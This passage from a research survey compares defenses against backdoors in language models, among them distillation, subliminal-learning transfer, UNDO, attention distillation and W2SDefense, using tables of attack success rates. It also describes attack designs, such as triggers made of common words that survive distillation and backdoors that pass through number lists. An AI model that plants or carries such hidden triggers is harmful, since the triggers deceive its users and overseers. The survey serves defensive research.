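| BadNets | 2.7%, 23.3% | 3.0%, 0.7% | −2.3 points |
| MTBA | 5.0%, 10.3% | 4.3%, 4.3% | 0.0 points |
| CTBA | 5.3%, 36.7% | 4.3%, 3.7% | −0.6 points |
| Sleeper | 4.7%, 21.0% | 3.7%, 5.7% | +2.0 points |
| VPI | 3.3%, 19.3% | 2.0%, 5.0% | +3.0 points |
| RLHF-p | 12.7%, 93.3% | 1.3%, 2.0% | +0.7 points |

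Three of the students complied with requests no more often when the trigger was present. In the other three, the trigger raised compliance by at most 3.0 percentage points, or nine requests out of 300, which may well be due to chance. De Muri and colleagues attribute the triggers' weak effect to the rarity of the trigger words, which appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all.

Five of the six rows are weak evidence because those teachers had weak backdoors. MTBA's trigger raised its teacher's compliance by only 5.3 points, so there was little to pass on to the student. An answer counted as harmful only if the judge scored it above 4 on a five-point scale, which probably lowered all the figures. RLHF-p is the most informative row, with ASR falling from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

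### Triggers made of common words

The same paper contains the strongest evidence against relying on distillation. De Muri and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger consists of several ordinary words that are each common in the distillation prompts but rarely occur together. The teacher misbehaves only when all of them are present, so its answers during distillation look normal. However, each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the attacker's behaviour. The student copies these small shifts over thousands of prompts and so learns to connect the words with the behaviour.

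They tried two goals, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The teachers had an ASR of 83% to 99%. All of the students below learned from Alpaca prompts, which the attacker had expected. Each cell gives the false trigger rate and then the ASR:

| Teacher and student | Harmful requests | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9%, 23.9% | 1.9%, 62.8% |
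| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B | 5.1%, 25.3% | 1.9%, 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3%, 63.3% | 1.7%, 49.7% |
| Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B | 21.1%, 20.7% | 3.3%, 68.6% |

The Llama-2 row is the closest comparison with the six earlier attacks. The settings are much the same, but the highest ASR in a student rose from 5.7% to 25.3%.

The French backdoor transferred in every pair, even from Llama-2 to Mistral, which a different company developed. The Mistral student complied with harmful requests slightly less often when the trigger was present, so there is no sign that it inherited the harmful-request backdoor, but it had become unsafe in general. The Qwen student had too. It complied with 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 4.3% for its teacher, and the trigger added another 18 points. Distillation can evidently damage a student's safety training even when it doesn't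 pass on the backdoor.

#### The choice of prompts

The attacker has to guess which prompts the defender will use. With a trigger built for Alpaca, Llama-3 students reached an ASR of 23.9% on Alpaca but only 7.8% on ShareGPT, which contains real ChatGPT conversations, and 8.9% on coding tasks. De Muri and colleagues count this as transfer to datasets the attacker did not expect, because the same students complied only about 2% of the time without the trigger. But students of a clean teacher complied with 9% of the requests on both ShareGPT and the coding tasks. The attacker had trained the poisoned teacher to refuse harmful requests more firmly when the trigger was absent, and its students learned this too, so on these two datasets the trigger mostly cancelled the extra caution.

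The attack worked better when the attacker prepared for several datasets. With a trigger built for Alpaca, ShareGPT and the coding tasks, the student distilled on ShareGPT had an ASR of 59.9%, the highest for harmful requests in this series. The French backdoor also spread more easily. A trigger built only for Alpaca gave an ASR of 50.2% on the coding tasks and 13.4% on ShareGPT, where students of a clean teacher never answered in French.

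De Muri and colleagues checked their explanation by removing every prompt containing any trigger word from Alpaca, then restoring the prompts in stages. The student's backdoor grew stronger as it saw more of these prompts. Most of the effect came from prompts with only one trigger word, probably because there were so many of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger words can't filter them out. Prompts the attacker has never seen, such as a company's own records, might weaken the transfer, but any English text shares many common words with the public datasets.

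#### The student's training settings

Gentler training reduced the transfer but did not reliably stop it. A learning rate five times the default raised the student's ASR on harmful requests from 23.9% to 78.9% and lowered its MMLU score from 60% to 38%. A student trained with LoRA on large batches had the lowest ASR, 11.0%. For the French backdoor, no setting brought the ASR below 28.1%.

### Learning from text instead of probabilities

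Small shifts in probability rarely show up in sampled text, so a defender might do better to use only the text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B to refuse whenever a trigger appeared, and these teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. The students learned from the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and differed only in whether they saw text or probabilities. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each student refused, according to a language model acting as judge:

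| Student | "BadMagic", text | "BadMagic", probabilities | Common words, text | Common words, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5% | 16.5% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.5% | 41.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on the teacher's text refused about as rarely as models never trained on a backdoored teacher's outputs. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities inherited part of the backdoor, and more of it when the trigger consisted of common words. The smaller student in each pair inherited less, but size may not be the reason. The larger students started from the same model as their teachers, which can itself affect how much of the backdoor they inherit.

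The "BadMagic" columns conflict with the earlier finding that rare triggers don't transfer, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Half of Mansurov and colleagues' poisoning data carried the trigger, and their backdoors were far stronger than most of those in the Llama-2 test. Any chat model also refuses readily, whereas the Llama-2 students would have had to give up safety training to comply with harmful requests. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their tests only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all four students showed the effect.

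#### How exact scoring hides a backdoor

The choice of measure could also have hidden the result. Mansurov and colleagues first counted only answers that contained the attacker's exact sentence. Every student had an ASR of 0.0% by that measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students worded their refusals differently. Some refusals gave the trigger itself as the reason, such as one that turned down a request for a database query containing "BadMagic" on the grounds that it isn't a valid keyword. An owner could easily mistake such an answer for ordinary caution about bad input.

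Sumit and colleagues distilled students from teachers that refused whenever the prompt contained "tq". When no distillation prompt contained the trigger, the students showed no sign of the backdoor in any of three model families. But the researchers counted only refusals that began with the exact words of the target sentence, so they may have missed paraphrased ones.

### When the trigger is in the prompts

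Distillation assumes that the defender's prompts are clean, which the defender can't check without knowing the trigger. Sumit and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption fails. They used 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained "tq", and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx", to see whether the students had learned the trigger itself or just a habit of refusing odd input. The trigger was either at a random place in the prompt or at the end:

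| Student | Refusals, trigger at random place | Refusals, other strings at random place | Refusals, trigger at end | Refusals, other strings at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.1% | 18.6% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.4% | 28.4% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 79.2% | 25.5% | 97.4% | 16.9% |

Putting the trigger at the end of 150 prompts was enough to transfer the backdoor almost completely. For Qwen, 60 prompts were too few. The backdoor transferred less well when the trigger was placed at random positions, perhaps because the surrounding text was different each time. The Qwen student refused triggered prompts no more often than prompts with other strings, so it had learned a general tendency to refuse unusual input instead of the backdoor.

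Llama and Gemma students hardly needed the teacher's outputs to learn the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues trained some of them on human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones, and these students still refused 87% to 93% of the time when the trigger was at the end of the prompt. Qwen students could not learn the backdoor without the teacher's outputs.

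The suspect's own training data is a convenient source of prompts for distillation and covers the right task, but it is also the most likely place to find the trigger. If the prompts contain the trigger, the student can learn the backdoor and a careless test can miss it. The Gemma students whose training prompts had the trigger at the end refused 85% to 88% of prompts with "tq" at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. Their teachers had refused 44% to 89% with it in the middle, so a tester who tried only the middle would have concluded that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor.

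### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Prompts unrelated to the trigger can also transfer the teacher's traits to the student. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with some open models.

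It depends on a shared starting model. Cloud and colleagues saw it when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. They gave a mathematical argument for this, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose that both models start from weights $\theta_0$ and that the teacher's training added a small change $\Delta$. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on the output. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

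$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least never away from it, whatever the input. A model with a different starting point has a different $J$, so this guarantee does not apply to its weights.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a backdoor could pass this way. Suppose the teacher changed two weights by 1 each, one that affects ordinary answers and one that mainly serves the backdoor. If the second weight affects ordinary answers a tenth as much as the first, then $J = (1,\ 0.1)$ and the student's step is $\eta \times (1.1,\ 0.11)$. The backdoor's weight moves toward the teacher's value, but only a tenth as far as the first weight, and it wouldn't move at all if it had no effect on ordinary answers.

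#### A backdoor hidden in number lists

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. These teachers then continued lists of numbers, and new Qwen3.5-9B students learned to match the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 of the lists. The data contained no names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French when the name was male or there was no name. Female names that were not in the teachers' training data worked nearly as well, at 20.2%.

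The transfer was much weaker when the student saw only sampled numbers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a different teacher and 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. The student began to answer in French after about 3.4 million lists. Its share of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

Several choices in these experiments favoured the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the answers that were most typical of the backdoored teacher, and they restricted the students' LoRA training to the attention layers, which they say is not standard practice. Results varied between runs, from 15.0% to 38.8%. They present the result as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how common it is.

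#### How far a defender should worry

Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals, and that removing this vector removes nearly all of the effect. Mansurov and colleagues trained all of their students' weights without LoRA and still found some transfer through number lists when the students matched the teacher's probabilities. These students refused an average of 9.9% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2% for untouched models.

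The highest figure among those students was 35.0%, for a Gemma student with the trigger "86465". That number was too large to occur in the lists, but its digits appeared throughout them, so this may be another case of a trigger whose parts are common in the data. Students that saw only sampled numbers stayed at 2.1%, but they trained on 3,000 lists rather than millions.

Other findings suggest that the transfer of traits from teacher to student is fragile. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites research in which teachers passed on a trait less strongly when they had acquired it through fine-tuning than when they had been instructed to show it. Most backdoored models also acquire their behaviour through training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that traits disappear when the student's system prompt differs between training and use.

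A defender can probably avoid this route by choosing a student from a different model family. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed with another skill, counting letters, that nothing passed from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. But a different family does not protect the student when the prompts contain the trigger's words, as the Mistral student's French answers show. Training only on the teacher's text helps in both cases.

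### What the student keeps

The student can lose rare abilities for the same reason it loses a rare backdoor. It learns only what the prompts bring out, so the defender needs prompts that cover everything the suspect model is supposed to do. A chatbot fine-tuned on a company's documents, for example, passes on only what its answers to the chosen prompts reveal.

The experiments give limited information about this loss. All but one of De Muri and colleagues' Llama-2 students scored 45% or 46% on MMLU, compared with 46% for the clean model they started from. Distilling barely changed their scores, so a defender who already had the clean model would have gained nothing on this test by doing it. The exception, the student of the RLHF-p teacher, scored 38%, the same as its teacher, so it inherited the teacher's lower accuracy but not its backdoor.

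Mansurov and colleagues come closer to testing useful knowledge. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and distilled them on unrelated questions. Students gained 4.8 points on GPQA on average, whether they learned from text or from probabilities. With the common-word trigger, students that learned from text refused 1.1% of triggered prompts, while students that learned from probabilities refused 57.5%. In this comparison, distilling through text transferred the gain but almost none of the backdoor. However, the gain amounts to fewer than ten of the 198 test questions, and the teachers had trained on those questions, so the students may have picked up memorised answers.

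Smaller students lose more accuracy. Sumit and colleagues' teachers, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, scored 55% to 64% on a sample of MMLU, while their students, with 0.5 to 1 billion, scored 37% to 46%. They attribute the drop to the students' size rather than the backdoor, since the Gemma students scored the same without any triggered prompts. Distillation can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests. De Muri and colleagues' Llama-3 students that learned from a clean teacher on mathematics problems complied with 20% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the teacher.

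Distillation takes little compute when the student starts as a pretrained model. De Muri and colleagues made two passes over the Alpaca prompts. Sumit and colleagues used about 300 GPU hours for all their experiments, including failed runs, and most of their models fit on a single 16 GB card. A student that starts from random weights needs more compute because it also has to learn the language from the teacher.

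### Adding noise before distilling

A defender with no clean pretrained model might damage the suspect model's own weights and use the result as the student. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* for the related problem of unlearning, or removing a known ability from a model, and did not test it on backdoors.

They first experimented on small models that had learned both English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They trained one of these models to copy the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then fine-tuned it on Korean text, it relearned the language quickly, so the ability had still been in its weights even though its outputs matched. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that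 had never seen it.

Full retraining from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO. It has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage its weights.
3. Distill the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy has recovered the wanted abilities.

The damage in the second step follows

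$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.3 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.3 = 0.218$. The amount of shrinking mattered more than the noise, and shrinking alone also worked.

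A larger $\alpha$ made the removed ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the model. For Korean, the benefit appeared at $\alpha = 0.2$ and grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. For multiplication and division, the benefit required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed.

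The first step of this method needs examples of the behaviour to remove, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have. The step may be unnecessary, since a backdoored model already behaves well on clean prompts, and distilling on those prompts would rebuild only the good behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018, adding noise before fine-tuning. However, a damaged copy is not a clean student, because it keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of every backdoor weight and has the same origin as its teacher, which is the condition under which subliminal learning occurs.

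The loss of ability was larger on a real model than on the small ones. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, and its MMLU score fell 4.88% on average. They attribute this to short training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

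## Correcting the suspect model with a clean teacher

Distilling into a separate student discards the suspect's weights, along with any ability that the distillation prompts don't bring out. The defender can instead make the suspect the student, training it on clean inputs until its internal signals resemble those of a cleaner teacher on the same inputs. Because training starts from the suspect's weights, abilities that the clean data doesn't cover are more likely to survive, but so is the backdoor.

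### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, developed the method for image classifiers. Their defender has 5% of the training data in clean form and no clean model, so the teacher has to come from the suspect itself:

1. Copy the suspect and fine-tune the copy on the clean data. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from here on.
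2. Train the original suspect on the same data to give correct labels and to produce attention maps like the teacher's.
3. Stop after a few epochs, once validation accuracy no longer improves.

These attention maps have nothing to do with the attention heads of a transformer. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel gives one number for every position in the image. The map adds up the squares of these numbers across the $C$ channels, so it shows which parts of the image the layer responds to most:

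$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

The suspect's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $F_T^l$ and $F_S^l$ are the activations of the teacher and the suspect after the $l$-th group of layers, and $\beta$ sets how much the maps matter.

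Suppose a layer has one channel for objects and one for a trigger in the corner of the image. On a clean photograph, the object channel outputs 3 at the object, and the trigger channel outputs 1 in the corner because the background faintly resembles the trigger. Squaring these outputs gives the suspect's map, (9, 1), or (0.994, 0.110) when scaled to length 1. If fine-tuning has halved the trigger channel's output in the teacher, the teacher's map is (9, 0.25), or (1.000, 0.028) when scaled. The suspect can reduce the distance between the two scaled maps, 0.083, by lowering its own trigger channel's output.

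Li and colleagues tested six attacks on a small image network, five on CIFAR-10 and the reflection attack on traffic signs. The column for plain fine-tuning is also roughly the teacher's ASR, since the teacher is a fine-tuned copy:

| Attack | ASR, suspect | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, attention distillation | Clean accuracy before and after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 85.7%, 81.2% |
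| Trojan | 100.0% | 71.8% | 19.6% | 81.2%, 79.2% |
| Blended pattern | 100.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% | 85.0%, 81.7% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% | 75.1% | 9.2% | 82.4%, 80.3% |
| Faint wave pattern | 99.9% | 9.2% | 2.5% | 84.4%, 82.0% |
| Fake reflection | 95.2% | 14.4% | 3.2% | 82.4%, 80.7% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 7.2% | 83.5%, 80.8% |

The corrected suspect model had a much weaker backdoor than its teacher, so it can't simply have copied the teacher. The correction worked much better with more clean data. With 1% of the training data, the average ASR was still 35.9% and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. With 20%, the ASR was close to zero.

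A teacher with low accuracy also worked. Li and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the 5% of clean images, and it reached only 63.8% accuracy. Using it as the teacher lowered the BadNets ASR to 4.7%. The corrected suspect model had 78.4% accuracy, seven points below its accuracy before correction.

In another test, the attacker put the trigger in the middle of the image, where the model's attention should be anyway. Against the strongest version of this attack, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 90.8%, while distillation left 5.8%.

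The main weakness of these results is that Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops too far, which doesn't require the trigger. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that too much of the backdoor survives when each attention map is matched separately, so they also match the relations between maps.

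### Attention distillation for language models

In a transformer, each attention head already produces a table of how much every token attends to every other token. Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, use these tables in place of the image channels. They square the entries, add them up over the heads of a layer, and compare the teacher's result with the suspect's using the same normalised distance. They also add a second term that matches the hidden states $h^n$, which include the word embeddings ($n=0$) and the output of every layer:

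$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} AT(a_T^n, a_S^n) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \beta \sum_{n=0}^{N} \text{MSE}(h_T^n, h_S^n)$$

$AT$ is the attention distance, $a^n$ the attention tables of layer $n$, $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ the classification loss and MSE the mean squared error.

The teacher is still a retrained copy of the suspect, but it learns from text in which some words have been split in two. Ding and colleagues split at least ten words per text, or 30% of them if that is more, each at a random point. For example, "a stirring, funny" film becomes "a st irring, fu nny" one, and the label stays the same. They chose this method because it disturbed the suspect's predictions more than other common ways of altering text. They say it pushes the model to learn more general features.

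The method reportedly removes backdoors from BERT about as well as defenses that need the pretrained weights, and keeps clean accuracy, using 20% of the clean training data. For SST-2, that is roughly 13,000 labelled sentences, while Fine-mixing used 64. The claim covers only three attacks (BadNets, LWP and one that changes a single word's embedding), all of which typically use a rare word as the trigger. Fragments such as "fu" and "irring" look much like rare-word triggers, so the teacher may mainly have learned to ignore odd strings. A backdoor triggered by grammar or style would be a harder test.

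### A small teacher for a large suspect

Making a teacher by fully fine-tuning a copy of the suspect is expensive when the suspect has billions of weights. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a teacher about 70 times smaller instead. Their defender has downloaded a large model and wants to adapt it to a task with LoRA. LoRA alone left the ASR at 82% or more for every rare-word and fixed-sentence backdoor in their main tests. Their method, W2SDefense, works as follows:

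1. Download BERT, which has 110 million weights, from its official source. Add a linear layer that stretches its features to the length of the suspect's hidden states, and fine-tune all of it on clean data.
2. Train the suspect with LoRA on the same data, with the loss

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\, T^2\, \text{KL}(p_T \,\Vert\, p_S) + \gamma\, \text{mean}\big(\lVert h_S - h_T \rVert_2^2\big)$$

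The first term rewards correct labels. The second matches the suspect's label probabilities $p_S$ to the teacher's $p_T$, both softened by a temperature $T=2$. The third, called feature alignment, pulls the suspect's final hidden state $h_S$ towards the teacher's stretched features $h_T$.

Their LoRA additions have rank 512, which is large for a method meant to change few weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, they contain a quarter as many numbers as the matrix.

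The attacker poisons the suspect with 1,000 examples. For the two review tasks, these come from a similar dataset to the user's own. CR contains customer reviews of products. Each cell gives the ASR after LoRA alone and then after W2SDefense:

| Task | Attack | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNets | 99.8%, 2.2% | 99.8%, 6.3% | 92.9%, 7.0% |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 99.9%, 9.8% | 90.2%, 10.0% | 83.1%, 10.9% |
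| SST-2 | Syntactic | 17.3%, 15.6% | 17.4%, 14.4% | 24.6%, 17.1% |
| CR | BadNets | 100.0%, 6.2% | 100.0%, 8.3% | 86.1%, 2.9% |
| CR | InsertSent | 99.8%, 17.9% | 82.3%, 10.6% | 100.0%, 5.0% |
| CR | Syntactic | 21.3%, 15.8% | 17.3%, 9.0% | 22.3%, 15.8% |
| AG News | BadNets | 83.6%, 7.1% | 98.0%, 9.3% | 98.5%, 6.8% |
| AG News | InsertSent | 90.7%, 8.7% | 91.6%, 32.8% | 99.5%, 8.4% |
| AG News | Syntactic | 94.8%, 37.6% | 95.2%, 46.8% | 77.6%, 16.4% |

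Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points over these 27 tests, and by at most 2.8 points. On models without a backdoor, it changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction.

The syntactic results on SST-2 and CR are weak evidence about the defense, because the ASR was already near 20% with LoRA alone, and a never-poisoned BERT has a syntactic ASR of 16.8% on SST-2. On AG News the same attack worked, and W2SDefense left Llama-3 and Vicuna clearly backdoored. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to unlearn when there are more than two classes. But the ASR of the rare-word backdoors on AG News always fell below 10%, so the kind of trigger must matter too. Qwen also kept an ASR of 33.7% on SST-2 under an attack that uses the prompt's wording as its trigger.

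Two small tests of W2SDefense go beyond classification. In summaries of medical reports, where the trigger made the model write "no special concern needed", the defense reduced the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2%. On mathematics problems, where the trigger made the model answer 0, the ASR fell to about 3%. Both attacks aim at a fixed output, which is the easiest kind of backdoor to remove and to score as removed.

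Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the loss separately, against InsertSent on SST-2:

| Loss | ASR, Llama-3-8B | ASR, Vicuna-7B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and feature alignment | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Most of the reduction in ASR came from feature alignment. Without it, matching the teacher's probabilities lowered the ASR by about 15 points on Llama-3 and Qwen and not at all on Vicuna. Adding probability matching to feature alignment lowered the ASR further only on Qwen, and raised it by four to five points on Llama-3 and Vicuna.

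The benefit of W2SDefense depends on the alternative. Fully fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data without a teacher left a BadNets ASR of 7.4% on Llama-3, 17.4% on Vicuna and 80.7% on Qwen, so the teacher was essential for Qwen but mostly saved computation for Llama-3. A defender could also discard the suspect and use the teacher alone. Zhao and colleagues don't report the teacher's accuracy, but BERT trained on all of SST-2 reaches about 92%, compared with about 96% for the corrected models. The four extra points may justify correcting the suspect, but a defender who only needs a sentiment classifier could get a backdoor-free one with much less work.

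MBTSAD came out a few months later and doesn't include W2SDefense among its comparisons. Independent tests of W2SDefense are hard to find.

### Why clean inputs might change the response to a trigger

Neither loss involves the trigger. A suspect model that kept its backdoor but matched its teacher exactly on every clean input would still get a perfect score, so any removal of the backdoor is a side effect of the training.

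One layer with weights $W$ shows when that side effect can occur. Suppose that the trigger adds $u$ to the layer's input, so that its effect on the output is $Wu$. A training step on a clean input $h_k$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g_k h_k^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ is the gradient at the layer's output. After training on a set of clean inputs, the trigger's effect is

$$(W + \Delta W)\,u = Wu - \eta \sum_k g_k\, (h_k \cdot u)$$

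The trigger's effect changes only if the clean inputs overlap with $u$. Suppose $W = (2, 6)$ and the trigger $u = (0, 1)$ adds 6 to the output. Training on the clean input $(1, 0)$ can correct its output without changing the 6. If the clean input is instead $(1, 0.1)$ and the teacher's output for it is 1, training moves $W$ to about $(0.42, 5.84)$, so the trigger still adds 5.84.

Li and colleagues argue that attention maps avoid this problem because they pool all the channels, so a backdoor neuron receives a training signal even when clean inputs don't activate it. But a neuron whose activation $F_i$ is exactly zero receives no signal, because the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$. The argument does hold for a neuron that is faintly active, like the corner channel in the earlier example.

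Training also changes the later layers, so the trigger's signal can stay just as strong but no longer produce the attacker's label. This probably explains why feature alignment worked so well in W2SDefense. BERT represents a sentence quite differently from Llama-3, so the suspect has to rebuild its final hidden states, and the old trigger direction may no longer produce the attacker's label. In a plot of Llama's features, the triggered sentences formed a separate cluster after LoRA alone but not after W2SDefense. By contrast, a teacher that is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect has much the same activations as the suspect on clean images. When Li and colleagues matched those raw activations instead of attention maps, the BadNets ASR stayed at 98.4%, compared with 3.8% for the maps.

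Zhao and colleagues offer a more theoretical explanation based on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good internal representation keeps the information about the input that predicts the output and drops the rest. They argue that W2SDefense increases the information that the suspect model's features carry about the correct output. But forgetting a trigger means dropping information about the input, which their argument doesn't cover.

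Attention distillation also seems to work partly by damaging the model and then repairing it. In one BadNets test, a single epoch cut clean accuracy from 85.9% to 47.3% and the ASR to 1.4%. By the fifth epoch, accuracy was back to 81.6% and the ASR was 4.2%. This resembles adding noise to a model and rebuilding it on clean data. When Li and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, the suspect model overfitted to its partly cleaned teacher, so they stop early.

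If backdoor removal is a side effect of distillation, it should depend on how much the clean data changes the suspect model. A test on generative models by Li and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, is consistent with this. Attention distillation left the backdoor mostly intact when the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned set, but removed it from three of four models when the data came from elsewhere. A defender who has the trigger can target the backdoor directly. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the suspect to answer triggered prompts the way a frozen copy of itself answers clean ones, but they have to recover the trigger first, so their defense isn't trigger-agnostic.

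The clearest evidence that W2SDefense can suppress a backdoor without erasing it comes from a variant that uses p-tuning instead of LoRA. P-tuning trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the language model's own weights frozen, yet the BadNets ASR on Llama-3 fell from 100% to 0.1%. Because the poisoned weights were unchanged, deleting the extra vectors would presumably bring the backdoor back. LoRA's additions are just as easy to remove unless they have been merged into the model. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor the 2021 paper on attention distillation tested whether the backdoor returned when a corrected model was trained further.

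## Removal and capability loss compared on the same models

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced each defense. Those papers used different models, attacks and test sets, so a defender can't choose between Fine-mixing and W2SDefense by comparing an ASR of 17% on BERT with one of 10% on Llama-3. Four teams have compared several of these defenses more directly by running them on the same backdoored models, but each team was also testing its own new method and found that it did best overall.

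| Team | Its own method | Defenses it re-tested | Suspect models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Lethe | Wanda, fine-pruning, attention distillation | GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama, Llama-2, DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 7 billion weights) |
| Tong and colleagues | Guided Module Substitution | PURE, averaging and TIES with one partner | RoBERTa-large, BERT |
| Li and colleagues, *Simulate and Eliminate* | SANDE | Attention distillation, Fine-mixing | Llama-2-7B, Qwen1.5-4B |
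| Lin and colleagues, *Backdoor Collapse* | Locphylax | Attention distillation, Fine-mixing | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |

SANDE and Locphylax fall outside the four families. SANDE learns a stand-in for the trigger, then trains the suspect model to answer normally when the stand-in is present. Learning the stand-in requires knowing at least part of the attacker's response. Locphylax plants two known backdoors in the suspect model and trains them away, which also weakens the unknown one.

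A team's own method has an advantage in tests like these because the team knows how to set it up. Tong and colleagues tuned their own method for the OLID tweets but mostly kept the default settings for the other defenses.

### A backdoor that needs several trigger words

CBA, with its scattered trigger words, was the hardest attack for most of the defenses that Chen and colleagues tested. These are their results on the Emotion tweets. Each cell gives the ASR and then clean accuracy:

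| Model | No defense | Wanda | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9%, 94.6% | 73.2%, 94.1% | 26.0%, 95.0% | 11.0%, 94.1% | 3.6%, 95.0% |
| GPT-J | 98.9%, 93.3% | 65.0%, 93.0% | 48.1%, 90.7% | 18.7%, 91.5% | 8.9%, 90.5% |
| Llama | 99.7%, 93.2% | 20.0%, 91.4% | 43.9%, 92.5% | 37.2%, 91.7% | 4.8%, 91.8% |
| Llama-2 | 100.0%, 91.3% | 54.7%, 90.5% | 14.0%, 78.9% | 17.1%, 89.8% | 3.1%, 92.9% |
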